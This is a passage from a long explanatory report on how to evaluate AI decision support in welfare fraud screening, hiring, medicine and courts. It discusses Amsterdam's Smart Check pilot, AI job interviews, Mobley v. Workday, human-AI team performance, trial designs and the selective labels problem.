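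The live pilot of Smart Check in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications, and the results were much worse. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The pilot would have looked like a success if the city had judged it by the number of people flagged.

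Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A score that is accurate for the first group will be far too high for the second. If *s* is the score and *q* the real probability, and the two groups differ only in their share of real cases, Bayes' rule gives

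$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50}$$

For a score of 0.56, *q* is about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance of being real cases, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough because the 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, many of whom had done nothing wrong. The true base rate was probably lower, which would make the problem worse.

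A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. It is also hard to compare the model precisely with people, because accounts of the pilot differ. The investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in that investigation, says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare the results only with those from earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

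The pilot's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultant. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

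## Does faster screening of applicants lead to better hires?

People whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud could at least appeal, but a job applicant whom software ranks too low usually hears nothing, and the employer is unlikely to find out about the mistake.

### How software screens applicants

Applicants can use a language model to tailor a résumé to an advertisement in minutes, and so easily apply for many more jobs. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes the usual sales pitch for screening software, which is that the software finds the best people in an "application tsunami" and humans decide who goes forward.

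Some employers use software that ranks résumés by how closely they match the job description. Others ask applicants to record answers to interview questions, and *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI now widely assesses the answers. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a much cruder method used by PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company whose software gives online applicants an "engagement score" for how much detail they provide and screens out those with low scores. Detail may be a fair sign of interest when applicants write it themselves, but a language model can supply it in seconds.

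Résumés can also overstate applicants' skills. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewed applicants for a technical job. About 21% of those who finished the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. Software that only matched keywords would have credited them with that skill.

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

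### Fast hiring and good hiring

Employers commonly track the number of applications screened, the time to hire and the cost per hire. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a company that reported saving over £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening. These figures don't measure how well the people it hired did their jobs.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and 200 of them would do the work well. A recruiter who spends a minute on each résumé needs almost 17 hours to read them all, but only 50 minutes if software picks out 50. The time saved is the same whether the software is excellent or picks names at random. However, about ten of the 50 would do the work well if the names were random, while a useful ranking might raise that to 30.

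Even with the useful ranking, the employer rejects 170 good applicants without reading their applications. Low recall here mostly harms the applicants. The employer may not mind, because it has only ten jobs to fill, whereas a benefits agency loses money on every fraud it misses.

Cost per hire can mislead too. An employer that spends £500 to hire someone who leaves after two months has paid £250 per month of work, while one that spends £800 on someone who stays eight months has paid £100 per month. To judge a hire, an employer needs to know how well the person works and how long they stay, and ideally something about the people it rejected.

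### Do people correct a biased ranking?

Wilson and colleagues tested whether human review removes racial bias from software's recommendations. They recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose applicants to interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth man's résumé was for a different occupation, to check who was paying attention.

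Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers designed to show no racial preference, a moderate one or an extreme one. The moderate preferences imitated those of real language models, or reversed them. Because participants had to choose three people, most picked two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that white applicants were the majority of those chosen.

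| AI's preference | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| None | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Usually white | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Usually non-white | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always white | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always non-white | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants copied a moderate preference in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only slightly. Those who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although that analysis was exploratory.

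Participants could hardly have noticed the moderate bias. Each person saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, and fair software could also produce a single set that favours two white applicants. To find the bias, an employer has to compare recommendations across hundreds of jobs, which a recruiter with four minutes and five résumés can't do.

The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants who used the AI to break the tie gave up no quality. The study doesn't show that they would have accepted a clearly worse applicant on the AI's advice, because the AI never recommended the unqualified man. Participants still picked him in 15% of all rounds, so carelessness was apparently a problem as well as deference. The researchers excluded those rounds.

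In the study described in Norton's article, participants followed biased recommendations 90% of the time only when the bias was most extreme and the jobs were high-paid. The participants were not professional recruiters, although the article's headline gives the 90% figure for recruiters and leaves out these conditions.

### When managers overrule a test

Managers who go against a recommendation do not necessarily make better hires. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test provider had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later job performance, and used the results to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

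Turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker stayed 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while controlling for location and changes over time. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and their chance of staying a year was 7.5 percentage points, or 23%, higher.

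The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired after the test arrived, and at the 445 managers responsible. Managers often overruled the ratings, and there are two likely reasons. A manager may have learned something useful in the interview, or may simply like an applicant for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. Hoffman and colleagues write the manager's satisfaction with a new employee as

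$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b$$

where *a* is the employee's value to the firm, *b* is everything else that appeals to the manager, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to it. *b* can also stand for honest mistakes, such as too much faith in a first impression. If *k* is zero, the manager overrules the test only because of better information, and the firm gets better employees as a result. If managers who overrule the test more often hire worse employees, some of them must be biased or mistaken.

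To compare managers, the researchers needed a measure that allowed for the applicants each one had to choose from. They counted an exception every time a manager hired someone while a person with a better rating went unhired, then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_n + R_h\,(G_n + Y_n)}{\text{maximum possible}}$$

*G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts *h* and *n* mean hired and not hired. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of the four other greens makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, the maximum, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average exception rate in the study was 22%.

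Managers who overruled the test more often hired employees who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output per hour, these employees were no more productive, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

This was not an experiment, and the data leave out job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would wrongly count that hire as an exception. The result also does not mean that every exception was a mistake. A firm that banned all exceptions would lose the cases in which a manager knew better.

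The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study went against a useful rating too often, while Wilson and colleagues' participants followed a biased one too closely. Hoffman and colleagues could judge the managers' decisions to go against the rating only because the researchers knew how long each employee had stayed.

### An experiment with AI interviews

Jabarian and Henkel provide the best evidence that automation can increase output without lowering quality. PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a telephone interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. Everyone who finished the interview then took a test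 of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Stayed a month, of those who started | 82% | 82% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more employees who stayed at least a month. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed the recruiters, only 13% predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be more likely to stay, while 48% predicted that they would be less likely to.

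The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows that people who started work were equally likely to stay whichever interview they had. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage for those interviewed by AI, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. The AI's advantage was that more applicants received offers and more of them started. This is still a gain, because a company that made more offers by lowering its standards would probably have kept a smaller share of its new staff. An abstract of a later version of the study, by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

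### Why the interviews worked

Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7%. Unlike the AI, a busy recruiter has other applicants waiting and saves time by stopping when an applicant lives too far away, but may also lose people who could have moved or taken a different job.

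Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's consistency gave recruiters better information. Recruiters did rate the AI's interviews more highly, although they could have been more lenient towards interviews they had not conducted. Some of the extra hires may also have come from reaching applicants before competing recruiters did, since applicants could talk to the AI at any hour.

The company also had a steady supply of vacancies. Recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough, so more good interviews led to more hires. An employer with only ten jobs to fill would still hire ten people, and would benefit only if the interviews helped it choose better people.

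The AI did not make hiring faster. Among successful online applicants, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. Recruiters could receive interviews at any time and had to review conversations they had not taken part in. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who judged the AI by time to hire would have scrapped it, even though it brought in more employees.

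It is also unclear how much money the AI saved. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with a cheap AI service, which also has a one-time setup cost of $10,000. At those prices, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews. But the estimate doesn't separately account for extra reviewing. If that reviewing costs more than $1.18 per interview, about half the cost of a recruiter's interview, the AI saves no money.

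About 7% of the AI's interviews failed for technical reasons, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. Yet 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI. They had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a person, so an employer that offers a choice should not assume the two groups are alike.

Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG Global Solutions after the study ended. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

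### What the results leave out

Both field studies concern jobs where many people do similar work and leave quickly. An employer can learn within weeks whether a new call-centre worker has turned up, finished training and stayed, but a month is far too short to judge an engineer or a head teacher. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian thinks voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

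An interview also measures different things in different jobs. Much of a customer service worker's job is speaking clearly on the telephone. For other jobs, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent AI interview may reward a communication style unrelated to performance.

Retention is a useful but incomplete measure. Employees may stay because they are good at the job or because they have no better offer. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, green-rated employees stayed longer than red-rated ones but produced no more per hour. The test predicted turnover well, as its maker advertised, but an employer that needed faster workers would have gained little from it.

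Neither study followed the people the employers turned down. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for those who were accepted. *Better Together* partly addresses this by checking applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months later. Of the applicants who had completed an AI interview, 23% of those who passed and 21% of those who failed reported a new job, compared with 41% of those the employer shortlisted. A new job shows that some employer wanted the person, but the study could not measure how well anyone worked or how long they stayed.

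Mistaken rejections become more serious when many employers use the same software. Suppose a qualified person has a 5% chance of getting an interview for each job. If 100 employers decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is over 99%. If they all make the same decision based on a single score, the chance stays at 5%. Real employers fall somewhere between these two cases, and exactly where is part of the dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*.

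### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday in February 2023, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability. He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and received almost no interviews (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*).

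That order, dated 16 May 2025, allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. It did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. They met it by alleging that Workday used one system to score, sort, rank or screen them all.

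Workday then asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing argues that the resulting order of 6 March 2026 changed very little. In June, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that the state's law did not protect non-residents who applied for jobs outside California, but the judge held that it could apply to discrimination at the company's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

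By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs were also asking to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the existing group of age claimants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

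Workday says it is a software vendor and "made none of the decisions" at issue. The case concerns three features: one compares résumés with job advertisements, another measures how well an application fits a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday repeats its argument that employers choose whether to turn these features on. It adds that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

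If that is true, many of the rejections had other causes. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail everywhere. Even if the features made rejection more likely, people would still report rejections from both groups. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of similar older and younger applicants, with and without the features. The data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, according to Workday, and their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

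The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin is due to hear both of Workday's November arguments on 9 March 2027.

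## How can a trial show whether decisions improved?

Employers that use Workday's AI features may differ in many ways from those that don't, so comparing their rejections reveals little about the AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which cases or reviewers get the AI, so other differences between the groups tend to even out.

The most informative trial measures how well people decide alone, how well they decide with the AI, and how well the AI's recommendations would do if people always followed them. All three measurements have to use the same kind of cases and the same weighting of mistakes. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency decide 70% of cases correctly alone and 78% with an AI that is right 85% of the time. The vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement of 8 percentage points, even as a critic complained, also correctly, that the caseworkers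 make the AI's decisions worse. With all three figures, the agency can see that the AI helps and that its caseworkers often overrule it when it is right.

Liu and colleagues point out that an institution has options other than software. A simple rule might pick out cases just as well, or the money might do more good spent on extra caseworkers. A trial can test these alternatives too.

### Are people and AI better together?

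Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They compared the results with their 2024 review of 106 experiments, which mostly involved older kinds of AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
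| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of +0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses in the 2024 review came from decision tasks, while the gains came from creating content. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

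These averages are a rough guide. Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results include a measurement of the AI alone, and the results vary widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The method also puts speed and accuracy on one scale, so finishing sooner counts as better performance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that gains in speed and accuracy are not equivalent in practice. A reviewer may even make mistakes because they are working faster.

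Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers in that review had experiments in which participants found out the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people using AI did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (+0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (−0.17), though both figures are uncertain. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Even if feedback does help, a caseworker who never learns which of her decisions were wrong is in much the same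 position as the participants who got no feedback.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still consider the evidence on doctors' use of language models to be preliminary. They recommend trials in real workflows that prioritize errors and patient safety.

### Scoring decisions against the information available

Hullman and colleagues list what participants in an experiment need to know before researchers can fairly call their decisions poor: the possible states of the world, the actions on offer, how likely each state is, how the evidence relates to the states, and the score for each action in each state. Researchers should also pay participants by the same score they use in the analysis, but only 7 of the 39 studies the team examined did so. Someone paid for each correct answer should accept a candidate who is 81% likely to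 be a real case, yet researchers who consider a wrongful action especially harmful might count that as an error.

The agency could test its caseworkers on the original list of 200 candidates, of whom 160 are real cases and 40 are honest people. Stopping payments to a real case earns 1 point, stopping payments to an honest person loses 5, and leaving payments alone scores 0. A mark on a file shows that an employer reported two months' wages on the same day. It appears on the files of 32 of the honest people and 16 of the real cases, and the caseworkers know all these figures.

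With these points, a caseworker should stop payments only if the person is more than 83% likely to be a real case. People without the mark are 95% likely to be real cases (144 of 152), and people with it are 33% likely (16 of 48). The best use of the file is therefore to stop payments to everyone without the mark and no one else.

| Decisions | Real cases stopped | Honest people stopped | Correct decisions | Points |
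|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everybody's payments | 160 | 40 | 80% | −40 |
| Stop nobody's payments | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| A caseworker who overlooks a quarter of the marks | 148 | 16 | 86% | 68 |
| Best use of the file | 144 | 8 | 88% | 104 |
| Perfect knowledge | 160 | 0 | 100% | 160 |

The caseworker is only 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible reader of the file but loses more than a third of the points. Stopping everybody's payments also looks far better than stopping nobody's when judged by accuracy, but it is worse.

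The caseworker is responsible for losing the 36 points between 68 and 104. Nobody could have earned the remaining 56 from the file alone, so 56 points is the most that phone calls or other new evidence could add. An agency that compared its caseworkers' scores with the score possible under perfect knowledge would blame them for both losses.

Hullman and colleagues divide the avoidable loss further. A caseworker may not know that one candidate in five is honest, may overlook the mark, may see it but give it too little weight, or may rightly doubt the case and accept it anyway. These problems need different remedies. A clearer screen would help someone who overlooks the mark but not someone who accepts doubtful cases to meet a quota. Asking participants for a probability as well as a decision helps distinguish the problems, because it shows whether they doubted the case.

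### Easier measures that mislead

Scoring real decisions takes work, so researchers often ask users whether they trust an AI or test whether users can predict what it will do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether these substitutes work. They used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI explained its judgment either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

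Buçinca and colleagues tested two versions of an AI that judged meals, one that explained its answers by showing similar meals and one that listed ingredients. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. Most trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer to use that version. In another experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 63% preferred the version that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with that version, compared with 63% with similar meals. An organisation that chose the version its staff preferred would therefore have let more of the AI's errors through.

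People were right 46% of the time without the AI and 72% of the time with it. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so this small experiment fits the pattern in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues.

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received an AI's recommendation required less evidence before saying yes than people without AI, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. They were also the fastest group, at 29 seconds per decision. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would see an improvement, even if the extra yeses should have been noes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely when it was wrong, and accuracy barely changed.

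Evaluators have to compare recall with what random flagging would achieve, as with the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes an AI that checks AI-generated adverts for scenes that show the product wrongly. It flagged 91% of the scenes that reviewers marked as faulty, but also 70% of all scenes. The reviewers could see the AI's flags while marking the scenes, which may have raised the 91%. People who set the correct answers for a trial should therefore work without seeing the AI's output.

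### Doctors who improved on weak advice

An experiment on sepsis treatment shows how much the quality of advice can differ from the quality of the decisions people make with it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines software that advises on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. The software finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

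The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that following its advice would have led to better results overall than the original doctors' decisions. But the advantage disappeared in the patients for whom doctors most want help, those with many abnormal test results or for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. For these patients, the software may have been worse than the doctors.

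Each of 228 American critical care doctors decided four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five experienced specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if the doctor chose a top-rated treatment. Doctors were randomly assigned to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Every doctor also decided one randomly chosen case without AI.

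| Advice | Optimal decisions | Estimate if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors' judgement. Testing the advice alone would have suggested that the recommendation would make decisions much worse.

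Doctors often seem to have used the recommendation as a starting point. When it was poor, 39% of them chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different choice of drugs, compared with 26% of doctors without AI. These treatments were optimal far more often than those further from the advice. Several doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

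However, the AI did not clearly help. Doctors achieved 47.1% alone, which is the fair comparison for the 56.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Doctors also copied poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. The explanation that they adapted the advice comes from a secondary analysis. The specialists' ratings are a substitute for knowing which patients would have survived.

A log of accepted recommendations would have been misleading too. Doctors chose exactly the recommended treatment in only 27% of cases, so a manager might have concluded that they were ignoring the software. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend measuring partial acceptance as well.

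### Cases, reviewers or sites

The simplest design randomises cases, as the AI job interview experiment did with applications. The same caseworker then decides some cases with the AI and others without it, so her strictness or skill can't explain a difference between the two groups. But what she sees in one case may change how she decides the next.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time. In a simple version of their model, the judge follows the scores only if more than a certain share of cases have them. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half of the cases will find no effect, even though providing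 them in every case would change the judge's decisions.

Reviewers may also respond less to an AI that labels too many people high risk or that they have seen make mistakes. Researchers influence both when they choose the model and its threshold. They could therefore randomly assign each reviewer to see advice in, say, 20%, 50% or all of their cases, and randomly choose which cases include it. They could then see whether the AI's effect changes as that percentage rises.

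*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed the effects of repeated exposure. It separates several effects that a single average would combine. The agency might, for example, try a tool that highlights possible errors in claimants' files and check after three months how many false positives its caseworkers catch.

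| Caseworker's experience with the tool | False positives caught |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 60% |
| Has it for the first time today | 75% |
| Has had it for three months | 50% |
| Had it for three months, but not today | 55% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 15 percentage points, and a one-day trial would show only this gain. Getting used to the tool lowers performance by 25 points, so its overall effect is a loss of 10. Caseworkers who lose the tool do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that their own skills have declined.

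To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, some receive it partway through the trial at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. With five periods, this design needs at least ten reviewers, one for each schedule, and many more for precise results. If only a few reviewers are available, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each reviewer either always or never has the AI. That gives a more precise estimate of the overall effect but can't separate its causes. Both designs assume that the AI stays the same throughout, which may be hard to arrange when vendors update their models every few months.

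Randomising reviewers also requires more decisions than randomising cases, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each reviewer decides *m* cases and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, those cases carry about as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 cases and a correlation of 0.05, the result is about 18, so adding caseworkers helps much more than giving each one more cases.

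If reviewers share a queue or discuss their work, those with the AI may influence those without it. Randomising whole offices or hospitals is then safer, but the trial needs enough of them that one unusual site can't determine the result.

### Testing the workload itself

All these designs can also test throughput if researchers randomise the number of candidates or the time for each one. The agency could randomly assign caseworkers to either the short or the long list, with either six minutes or 72 seconds per candidate. With the error rates from the earlier example, and a wrongful action that does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the results would be:

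| Candidates and time for each | Caseworker hours | Correct actions | Wrongful actions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, six minutes | 20 | 152 | 10 | 132 |
| 200, 72 seconds | 4 | 152 | 32 | 88 |
| 1,000, six minutes | 100 | 427.5 | 137.5 | 152.5 |
| 1,000, 72 seconds | 20 | 427.5 | 440 | −452.5 |

The long list gives the best result with enough time and by far the worst without it. A trial that used only the short list would suggest that hurrying does modest harm, and one that gave everybody six minutes would suggest that longer lists are an improvement. The agency has to vary both list length and time to discover the danger of combining a long list with too little time.

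Each caseworker should keep the same pace for weeks, since the participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared. The agency could use closed cases for the hurried groups, so no mistake would cost anyone their rent money. It would also need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the candidates, including those the caseworkers rejected, to find out which decisions were right.

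Existing experiments vary the time allowed more often than the number of candidates. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a time limit raised experts' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale based on how far they moved towards its estimate. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. That study used the deadlines to check a new measure of reliance, assuming that less time leads to more reliance, so it is weak evidence for that assumption.

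A hospital could vary the threshold for its alerts from shift to shift. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a system in which a physician assistant can check only a limited number of patients per shift, including those already in treatment. Beyond that limit, patients who need treatment get it late. A trial should record delays for all patients, because extra alerts might help the patients they flag but delay treatment for others.

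A tool that improves decisions made at a comfortable pace may not improve them under a real workload. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students checked debt cases that a court could decide without hearing from the debtor. With AI assistance, they were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. But they had more time than staff at the Los Angeles court the tool was meant for, who average about four minutes per case. That court's decisions could improve, since an audit of 188 judgments it had granted found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them. Repeating the experiment with a four-minute limit would show whether staff still have time to check the AI's citations.

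### Workload and patients in MASAI

In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by about 44%. The trial also measured what later happened to patients. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial whose main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed, known as *interval cancers*. Finding more cancers would not have been enough to show that screening improved, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. After two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group with standard screening.

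The AI method passed the trial's test for being no worse because the researchers could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, the limit they had set in advance. Gommers and colleagues estimated a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the university's headline claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" may not hold elsewhere. An 18% rise would matter to patients, so a health service has to judge whether saving so much work justifies that uncertainty.

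The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years without the AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers that the next screening round would have found later, and others may never have caused harm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question, because cancers that the AI only found earlier should be missing from the AI group's totals in those rounds.

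## How can quality be measured when the outcome is late or never seen?

The MASAI researchers could count the cancers that screening missed because doctors later diagnosed them, but a benefits agency rarely finds out about the fraud its software misses.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave its name to the difficulty that a decision can determine whether its outcome is ever seen. In the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant before trial. Employers face the same difficulty with the applicants they reject.

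Suppose an investigator at the invented agency looks closely at all 200 people whom the software flagged and finds 160 false claims. The investigator can then put precision at 80%, but the findings fit both of these situations:

| | 1,000 false claims in total | 200 false claims in total |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged and investigated | 200 | 200 |
| False claims found | 160 | 160 |
| False claims never flagged | 840 | 40 |
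| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 16% | 80% |

The investigator's files would look the same in both situations, but lowering the threshold could uncover much more fraud in the first and would mostly cast suspicion on honest people in the second.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the software recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the software recommended approving, there was no repayment record to check because the loan was never made.

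### Investigating people nobody flagged

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the people the software passed over. In the first situation, the agency would find about eight false claims in 1,000 such investigations. It could then estimate that it was missing between about 350 and 1,570 cases, which means a recall of between 9% and 32%. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out the second situation. However, about 992 of the people investigated would be honest. The agency could get a better estimate for the same money by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results.

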